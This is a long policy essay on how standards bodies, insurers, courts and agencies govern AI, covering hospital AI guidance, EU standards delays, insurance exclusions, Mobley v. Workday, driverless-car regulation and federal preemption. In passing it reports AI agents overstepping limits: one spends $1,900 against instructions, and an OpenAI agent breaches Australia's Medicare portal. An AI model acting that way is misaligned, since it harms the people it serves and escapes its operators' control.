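In June 2025 the Joint Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, to spread good practice to more than 80% of American health care organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). Three months later they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which asks hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, protect patients' data, check for bias and train staff. Under the guidance, hospitals should also ask vendors how they tested a tool, and should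 check tools that affect clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

To prepare the guidance, the Joint Commission met industry representatives, surveyed the hospitals it accredits and reviewed existing frameworks, including NIST's. CHAI has nearly 3,000 member organisations, such as health systems, patient groups, large companies and start-ups. Anyone can join, but some members sell AI to hospitals. The guidance puts the duties on hospitals and is not meant to direct how developers build their tools.

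It also asks hospitals to report AI safety incidents voluntarily to an independent organisation that hides their identity. The two bodies argue that this avoids a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation. Hospitals may well report more candidly if nobody can trace a mistake to them, and other hospitals could learn about a faulty tool sooner. But a patient could not learn from these reports which hospital had the problem.

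The Joint Commission began offering a voluntary AI certificate on June 1, 2026. The programme assesses whether a hospital has sound governance, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. It does not certify individual tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore use a poor diagnostic tool, though its own checks should reveal the fault. Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, was the first to earn the certificate, according to its *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

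The guidance could affect hospitals that never apply. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a patient lost part of his leg after staff failed to act on signs that his cast was cutting off circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury treat the Joint Commission's accreditation standards as evidence of what the hospital should have done. A patient's lawyer could try the same with the AI guidance, although the hospital would reply that the guidance is, by its own description, initial and high-level. The Joint Commission could also move parts of it into its accreditation standards, which would make them close to compulsory for most hospitals without a vote in Congress.

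### Why Europe's standards came late

The EU's AI Act gives standards bodies a formal role. The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and describes many of those duties broadly, such as having an "appropriate level of accuracy". In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to supply the technical detail by April 2025. A company that follows a standard the Commission has approved gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must assume it complies with the matching duty unless they can show otherwise.

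A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the standards, with experts nominated by national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The group had reason to stress the imbalance, but the imbalance fits how experts are funded. They usually need an employer to pay for their time, and a company that will have to follow the standard is more willing to pay than a charity.

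The committee missed its deadline. It had to reach consensus among many countries on questions that researchers still dispute, such as how to measure bias. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency shortcuts, including skipping a final vote on some drafts. They hoped to finish around the end of 2026, months after the high-risk duties were due to start in August.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start once standards or other guidance were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states kept only the fixed dates, which became law in the Digital Omnibus.

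| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

This delay was avoidable even though the committee was late. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, and companies could have complied without either. But many companies had lobbied for more time, and the missing standards gave them a strong argument. Job applicants, who would have had protection from August 2026, had no vote on the private committee whose lateness became a reason to postpone it.

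In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), the EU's highest court ruled that the public is entitled to see standards that form part of EU law. Standards bodies had previously sold these standards and kept them under copyright.

### How an insurance exclusion moves a loss

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays for lawyers and damages when a customer or stranger sues over an injury. An exclusion is a clause listing losses the insurer won't cover. Many insurers copy their wording from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk, and file it with state insurance regulators before using it.

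ISO has offered three exclusions for generative AI since January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

| ISO form | What it removes from the policy | Example of a claim that loses cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel | A shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice and a customer is hurt |
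| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advert libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for finished products and work | A manufacturer's AI-written manual causes a fire |

Suppose a garden shop's chatbot tells a customer that he can use a charcoal grill indoors. He suffers carbon monoxide poisoning and wins $400,000, and the shop's lawyers cost $100,000. Under an ordinary policy with a $1 million limit, the insurer would probably pay the whole $500,000. If the policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the shop must pay instead. If it has only $150,000, it will probably go bankrupt, and the customer will lose most of his award because of a clause in a contract he never saw. If the policy includes only CG 40 48, he would still be paid, because that exclusion doesn't apply to bodily injury.

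The exclusions define generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. They apply to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that courts in many states read broadly. An insurer might therefore refuse a claim because an employee used a chatbot to draft safety instructions that she then printed and signed. As of July 2026, no leading case had shown how courts would read the exclusions.

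It is also unclear how many insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers file them and expected rapid adoption, though she thought some would hold back for fear of losing customers. Insurance Intel's *ISO Makes AI Excludable* argues that standard wording can change a market in a single renewal cycle and push AI risks into cyber, technology and specialist policies. Something similar happened with data breaches. ISO exclusions began removing them from general policies in 2014, and companies that wanted cover bought separate cyber insurance.

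The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It rules out claims arising from almost any use or development of AI, and even from a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-made.

Insurers have a better reason for caution than the technology's novelty. An error in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, which insurers can afford less easily than one very large claim. An executive at the insurance broker Aon made this point to the *Financial Times* in November 2025. Regulators fear the same danger when many banks share one model.

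### Cover that comes with conditions

Some insurers sell cover for AI instead of excluding it, and they inspect the system first. Munich Re, a German company that mostly insures other insurers, has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It tests a system and covers losses if the system later does worse. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Independent auditors test an agent against the standard before the company arranges insurance.

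Insurers have a good precedent for preventing harm. Hartford Steam Boiler began insuring boilers in 1866 and sent engineers to inspect them, because preventing explosions saved it from paying claims. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments because they have the data and lose money when they get it wrong. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays to improve a customer's safety may lose that customer to a competitor the next year, and it can usually protect itself more cheaply by raising prices, capping payments or adding an exclusion.

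Abraham and Schwarcz's argument fits generative AI better for now. A boiler inspector knows what causes explosions and can return to the same boiler next year, whereas an AI developer may replace a model several times during a one-year policy, and no insurer has decades of claims from which to calculate a price. Insurers can also influence only customers who need them. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for legal claims because insurers would not offer them enough cover.

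### What a court needs

A court can't act until someone sues. In the United States, the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused, and the court must have jurisdiction over the defendant. Several AI harms don't meet all of these conditions. Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that agencies, by contrast, can act on a potential or systemic risk before anyone is hurt.

| Harm | What is missing |
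|---|---|
| Voters believe a fake political ad | A plaintiff, because no voter can easily show a personal injury; the candidate can sue for defamation |
| Trading agents learn to collude without messages | A legal wrong, because competition law requires an agreement |
| A developer releases a model that could help build a weapon | An injury, until someone uses it |
| A stranger abroad misuses a model that anyone can download | A defendant whom the court can reach |
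| An agent overspends by a few hundred dollars | A claim worth suing over, and often a public court, because the contract requires arbitration |

The families suing over chatbots and suicide have suffered a terrible injury and have a rich defendant, and their cases depend largely on causation and free speech. People rejected by hiring software, by contrast, may not even know that software assessed them.

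### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree and years of experience in IT support. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software handles applications for thousands of employers, and that every employer turned him down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

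He complained in June 2021 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the lead federal agency on job discrimination. The EEOC dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

His case rests on disparate impact, the rule that an employer can break the law by using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without good reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. A plaintiff must show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. Suppose software recommends 30% of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 18% of 1,000 older ones. The older group's rate is 60% of the younger group's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of disparate impact by race or sex, and courts use similar comparisons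 for age.

Workday argued that it could not be liable for discrimination because the law binds employers and employment agencies, and it only sells software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. She gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and under Workday's reading of the law the vendor would not be liable either. She called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". Workday asked her to leave any fix to Congress, but she replied that Congress had already dealt with the problem by including employers' agents in the statutes.

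The federal government then withdrew from this kind of case. The EEOC had supported Mobley in 2024, citing its guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC was closing its remaining disparate impact complaints. The EEOC was clearly the lead regulator here, and it stopped enforcing rather than waiting for another agency to act.

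The order did not change the statutes, so private plaintiffs could continue their lawsuits. Three weeks later, the district court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software, according to court filings cited in Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Judge Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

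In March 2026 she also ruled that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had decided the opposite. Workday argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined an earlier ruling in the applicants' favour, but HR Dive (2026) reports that she found the EEOC's long-standing reading of the law persuasive on its merits. The agency's interpretation still helped plaintiffs after the agency had stopped bringing such cases. AARP, which represents older Americans, had filed a brief supporting the theory, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In July the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on the question (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

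In June 2026 the federal judge in the Workday case allowed claims under California law from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools at its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she held Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, so if higher courts agree, the state's legislature and judges could in effect set hiring rules for the whole country. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software treats signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a reason to reject people.

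Workday denies wrongdoing and says its software considers only qualifications. On November 10, 2026, it asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse larger groups for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- Almost none of the people who joined can show that the challenged features ever scored them, because each employer chooses whether to switch the features on.
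- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday had to hand over does not record it.
- The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

The point about scoring is serious, because someone the software never assessed has no claim against its maker. The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds. People who joined the case because nearly every employer had rejected them would be expected to report rejections everywhere, so their experience can't show whether the software lowered older applicants' chances overall. Some of the missing ages may be recoverable from résumés, since Mobley's gives 1995 as his graduation year. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

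By then almost six years will have passed since Mobley went to the EEOC, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. His lawsuit has already changed the law by making it much riskier for vendors to argue that they only sell software. But it also shows how much courts depend on records that companies happened to keep. California has dealt with part of this problem through rules that, since October 2025, have required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

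### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people hurt by AI to prove their case. Member states will apply it through their national laws to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless.

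The directive helps victims with evidence in ways that might have helped Mobley. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that their account is likely. A developer remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale while it still controls the product, for example through updates. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative, which addresses the difficulty of pursuing a company abroad.

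The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to personal property or data. Dana could not use it to recover her $1,900, because a purely financial loss doesn't count. A rejected job applicant could not use it either. Under the directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but a victim can't rely on the AI Act's high-risk duties until those duties start in December 2027 or later.

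A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these people. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault, including some for discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had called the directive unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the product rules, while supporters warned that without it victims would face 27 different national systems.

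A rejected applicant in Europe must therefore rely mainly on discrimination law. In *Meister* (2012), a 45-year-old woman asked a German company whether it had hired someone else and why it had turned her down. The EU's highest court held that she had no right to an answer, but that a national court could count the company's refusal against it.

### Speed, information and objections

| | Standards bodies | Insurers | Courts |
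|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three months for the hospital guidance; more than three years for the EU's AI standards | About a year, as policies come up for renewal | Years, with interim rulings on the way |
| Information | What members and companies choose to share | What customers disclose, and audits if the insurer insists | Whatever a judge orders the parties to hand over, if it exists |
| Who can object | Members, and anyone during a public consultation | Customers, by bargaining or leaving; state insurance regulators | The parties; outsiders can file briefs |
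| Effect on harm | Can prevent it if someone enforces the standard | Mostly prices it or refuses it; can prevent it by requiring precautions | Mostly compensates for it; can order a company to stop |

The faster routes tend to give people less chance to object. An insurer can change its policy wording for thousands of customers in a year, partly because the people those customers might injure have no say in the negotiation. A court lets each side contest every step, which is one reason Mobley's case is still unresolved. Europe's standards bodies consult widely but still hear mostly from companies.

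Decisions by standards bodies, insurers and courts also change what the others can do. A standard gives courts a benchmark for judging a company's conduct and gives insurers a list of precautions to demand. Large court awards encourage companies to buy insurance, but they also encourage insurers to exclude AI risks from their policies. If the generative AI exclusions become common, a victim could win in court against a small company and collect very little, and large developers would be almost the only defendants able to pay.

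## What changes when one body is put in charge?

Derek Mobley needed 17 months in court to establish that he could sue the company whose software screened his job applications. Driverless cars raise fewer doubts about responsibility because one federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), clearly leads on vehicle safety. They can therefore be compared with cases in which nobody leads.

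### Driverless cars

Under a 1966 statute, NHTSA writes safety standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall it, even if it meets every standard. The states license drivers, write traffic laws and decide who pays after a crash. A driverless car blurs this division because its software is part of the vehicle and is also the driver.

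In February 2016, NHTSA told Google that it would treat a self-driving system as the "driver" in several standards written for humans. By late November 2026, the CFPB had given no comparable answer on whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under Regulation E.

NHTSA was slower to impose duties. Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011, and other states followed while NHTSA published voluntary guidance. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In June 2021, 39 months later, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. By comparison, Utah had no lead regulator to push it and regulated mental health chatbots 28 months after the first complaints about Replika.

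NHTSA's order originally gave companies one day to report a serious crash. The agency has amended the order several times, and in April 2025 it extended the deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. The Trump administration loosened the reporting requirement but kept it, in the same spring that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents.

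The reports matter because NHTSA can act on them. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has recalled its software several times, including once in December 2025 after some of its cars drove past stopped school buses. Such a recall is usually a software update that doesn't require taking the cars to a garage.

A crash in San Francisco shows how NHTSA and a state can check each other. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise, and suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise had left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA too, and later paid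 a $1.5 million penalty. Landau would call this duplication useful, because Cruise had to mislead two agencies that talked to each other.

Some matters still fell between the federal agency and the states. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Texas had solved this in 2017 by making the owner of the driving system its legal operator. Since July 2026, California has let police send a notice to the manufacturer. Cities have the least power. San Francisco's firefighters logged dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in their way, but the state issues the permits, not the city.

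NHTSA's record suggests that a lead regulator gets information sooner. A robotaxi company has five days to report a serious crash, while Australia's government waited three months to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. But cars also differ from chatbots in ways unrelated to who leads. A crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and often video, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Only a handful of companies run robotaxis, and the 1966 statute covers any defect in a vehicle, so NHTSA did not have to reinterpret it much. Having a lead regulator is also not enough to produce action. The CFPB leads on Regulation E but has left the question of agents open, and the EEOC led on hiring discrimination until it stopped pursuing cases like Mobley's.

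### Ways to share power on purpose

Congress rarely merges agencies, so most shared powers stay shared. In "Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space" (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that agencies can keep much of the benefit of overlap if they coordinate, and sorted the tools for doing so into four kinds. Some of the examples and weaknesses in the table are not theirs.

| Tool | Example | Weakness |
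|---|---|---|
| A duty to consult | The CFPB must consult the banking regulators before it proposes a rule, and must answer their written objections | The duty begins only if the CFPB decides to write a rule |
| An agreement between agencies | Since 1971 the FTC has led on most advertising of food and non-prescription medicines, and the FDA on their labels | Either agency can withdraw, and outsiders can rarely enforce the agreement |
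| A joint rule | In 2010 the EPA and NHTSA issued matching standards on cars' greenhouse gases and fuel economy | Every agency must agree; the five that wrote the Volcker Rule needed more than three years |
| A presidential lead | President Biden told the White House science office to write the rules on DNA screening | A new president can cancel the assignment |

The joint standards for cars are the most encouraging of these. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA had argued that regulating carbon dioxide would intrude on the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department. Three years after losing, it set standards jointly with NHTSA, and carmakers got one set of targets they could meet with the same vehicles.

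None of these tools gives an agency a power it lacks. If the FTC and the FDA agreed on which of them handles general chatbots that people use as therapists, each would have one less reason to wait, but the FDA would still have to show that the developer intends a medical use.

### Biotechnology since 1986

The United States has already tried to govern a new technology by dividing it among existing agencies. In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It was based on the view that existing laws were adequate and that agencies should focus more on what a product is and does than on how it was made. The framework assigned food and drugs to the FDA, pesticides and many microbes to the EPA, and plants to the Department of Agriculture (USDA). Where two agencies had authority over the same product, it usually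 named one to lead.

This settled many questions quickly and without a new law. A company with an insect-resistant maize plant knew that the USDA would judge the field trials, the EPA would judge the insecticide in the plant, and the FDA would judge the food.

Regulation worked less well for products that did not fit the statutes. The USDA's authority came from laws on plant pests, which covered most early engineered crops because their developers had used genetic material from a bacterium that causes plant disease. In 2011 the department concluded that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant grass that the company Scotts had made without such material. The FDA regulated an engineered salmon by treating its altered DNA as an animal drug, and approved it in 2015 after about 20 years. In 2017 the FDA also gave the EPA responsibility for engineered mosquitoes that companies release to reduce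 mosquito numbers, six years after the FDA had begun work on them.

The National Academies reviewed the system that year in *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* and found it complex and fragmented. They warned that new products might require more staff and expertise than the agencies had. In Gersen's terms, the framework handled overlap well but underlap badly. General-purpose AI looks more like the grass than the maize, because its developer can often stay outside a statute by making no claims about what it is for.

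### Four British regulators and one forum

In 2020 Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. The forum has a chief executive and a joint work plan but no legal powers. A House of Lords committee argued in 2021 that cooperation needed a statutory basis and parliamentary oversight, but the government left the forum voluntary.

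Its most practical experiment was the AI and Digital Hub, which opened in April 2024 for a year with government funding. A firm whose product raised questions for at least two of the regulators could submit them once and get a joint reply, though the advice was informal and not binding. This made it easier to find out which regulator has which powers, one of the obstacles Buzbee described, but mainly for companies. The hub did not take complaints from the public.

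AI agents suit such a forum because one purchase by an agent can raise questions of payment, privacy, competition and consumer law. In October 2025 the forum asked firms which rules across its members' fields made agents hard to build or use. If Dana's case arose in Britain, the forum could bring it to all the relevant regulators together, but it could not decide who refunds her. It also could not help Ofcom with Grok's stand-alone app, because only Parliament could widen Ofcom's powers.

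### The case for an AI agency

If coordination cannot create missing powers, a legislature might give them to a new body. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock argues that the United States may need serious regulation of AI within a few years and that the federal government can't build the expertise for it in days or months. He doubts that states can substitute for the federal government. Illinois will require audits but gave no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors, whom the developers choose and pay, so auditors would compete to cause the least trouble for their clients. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and remove auditors who approve everything.

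The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, the new office would license auditors, write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and receive reports of serious incidents. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could go to court.

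These limits address many of Anthropic's complaints about the June order that disabled its models without giving details of the danger. The bill would also stop other officials from restricting a frontier model on the same grounds by other means.

Critics of creating a new AI agency can point to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Congress created it in 2010 from consumer protection powers held by seven agencies, partly because none of them had made consumer protection its priority. The bureau became the clear lead regulator, but 15 years later a change of leadership was enough to stop much of its work. One strong agency gives an administration or a lobby a single place to apply pressure. An AI agency might also know models well but know little about medicine, banking or elections, where much of the harm occurs.

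Then Congress would have to decide what the agency covers. The FRONTIER Act sets the boundary by computing power and money. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must write a framework and undergo audits only if, over the previous three years, they have taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that had taken in $40 million in that time and spent $2 billion on a dangerous model would be exempt from both duties, though it would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by rule, but they would need to be lowered if training became cheaper.

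The bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only certain kinds of incidents in which a single incident causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The table shows where that boundary would fall.

| Harm | Would the new office clearly cover it? |
|---|---|
| A frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes, if the help was not otherwise publicly available |
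| A specialised biology model does the same | Usually not, because such models have needed far less computing power |
| An AI agent spends $1,900 against instructions | No |
| Many agents empty a bank on one day | Probably not, because a lawful withdrawal is neither theft nor a cyberattack |
| A chatbot encourages users to harm themselves | No, because these deaths happen one at a time |
| A campaign publishes a deceptive video | No |

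A wider scope would cover more harms but would put the office in charge of banks, hospitals and broadcasters that already have regulators. Trahan and her co-sponsors chose a narrow scope, which gives the release of powerful models a lead regulator and leaves most of the other problems that regulators share as they are.

### Preemption without a statute

The bills in Congress would decide what happens to state AI laws as well as which federal body leads. Federal law can override state law only through the Constitution, an act of Congress or an agency using a power that Congress gave it. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, and a group of lawmakers opposed the attempt in a letter published by the office of Rep. Matsui (2025).

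On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that would not suspend their laws.

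The order moved slowly because its parts depended on each other. The FCC had to consider a national disclosure standard within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list. Commerce missed its March 11 deadline and still had not published the list that spring, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. The FTC issued its proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months late. The proposal describes laws like Colorado's as partly preempted, but a policy statement has no binding force, and the privacy group EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state laws.

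Colorado's law was the only one the order singled out (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. The department's announcement relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so a victory would not have shown that federal law preempts state AI rules. In May, before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Polis had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

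By late November 2026, no statute had followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the question will go to a House with a Democratic majority in January. The proposals differ most on whether states could set stricter rules than the federal ones.

| Proposal in 2026 | State laws it would override | What would replace them | Position by late November |
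|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a June draft | For three years, any law "specifically regulating" the development of models | Federal safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | The sponsors introduced its frontier model provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | The same kinds of duty, plus emergency orders | In committee; Trahan now wants a floor |
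| Senate talks, September | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | A duty to design against catastrophe, and a power to block releases | No agreed bill |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Weaker laws only | Federal safety requirements and emergency powers | An outline, with the text to come |

The Senate's talks, run by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, reopened the question of who leads. Stan reports that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, who call it a floor and not a ceiling, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

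### When the states may not act

Companies reasonably complain about having to follow 50 sets of rules. A firm that sells a companion chatbot nationally must follow different state laws on what the bot discloses, how often it interrupts and what happens to users' data. Sometimes the firm can satisfy all of them by following the strictest, but it must still pay lawyers to work out which law that is, and one state ends up setting the rule for the country. The executive order stresses the burden on start-ups.

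This argument is weakest for the laws that Congress is most likely to override. The main duties in the state laws on frontier developers apply only to companies with very large revenues, which can afford the lawyers. The chatbot and hiring laws affect start-ups more, but the order exempts child safety from its proposed override, and the FRONTIER Act would leave in place laws that protect minors, as well as most rules on how businesses use AI.

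Opponents of preemption fear that it would stop states from acting before Congress does, as Virginia did on sexual deepfakes, Texas on political ones, Utah on therapy chatbots and California on frontier models. Bullock would accept strong federal duties replacing the equivalent state ones, but he thought the June draft went much further. Its definition of "development" included training and testing before release, and courts tend to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. A chatbot law that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model might therefore have been preempted too. He worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the technology improves.

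The mortgage market shows what can happen when a federal body overrides state laws and does little itself. In the early 2000s several states passed laws against predatory lending. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) declared that most of them did not apply to national banks. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban abusive mortgage practices since 1994 but wrote broad rules only in July 2008, after the crash had begun. Lei Ding and colleagues (2012) found that national banks' mortgages in states with strict laws got riskier after the OCC's decision, compared with those of lenders that the states could still regulate. Many of the worst loans came from lenders the decision never covered, so it was at most one cause of the crisis. Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state laws in 2010.

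Vehicle law handles the problem better. A state may set its own standard for an aspect of a car's performance only until a federal standard covers it. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), truck makers argued that federal law blocked lawsuits over the lack of antilock brakes. A court had earlier suspended the federal brake standard, and the Supreme Court held that a standard not in force could not displace state law. Under this model, California's duties would lapse only when equivalent federal ones took effect.

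That timing matters because agencies miss deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the most important rules. The White House science office had 90 days to replace the DNA screening framework and took 18 months, half the length of the three-year freeze proposed in the June draft. Buzbee's "Asymmetrical Regulation" (2007) argues that floors and ceilings in preemption differ in kind. A floor lets other governments correct a federal mistake, whereas a ceiling makes one body's choice final everywhere, including a choice to do nothing.

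However, blocking every federal bill would not leave AI decisions to the states alone. Without a statute, Bullock expects the White House and the security agencies to keep deciding case by case, as they did in June, under powers not designed for AI.

A floor is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to judge which state laws are "more protective". Suppose a federal rule gives developers 72 hours to report any loss of control over a model, while a state requires a report within 24 hours, but only if someone was hurt. The state's rule has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents, so a lawyer could argue either way. Until a court decided, a careful developer would follow both.
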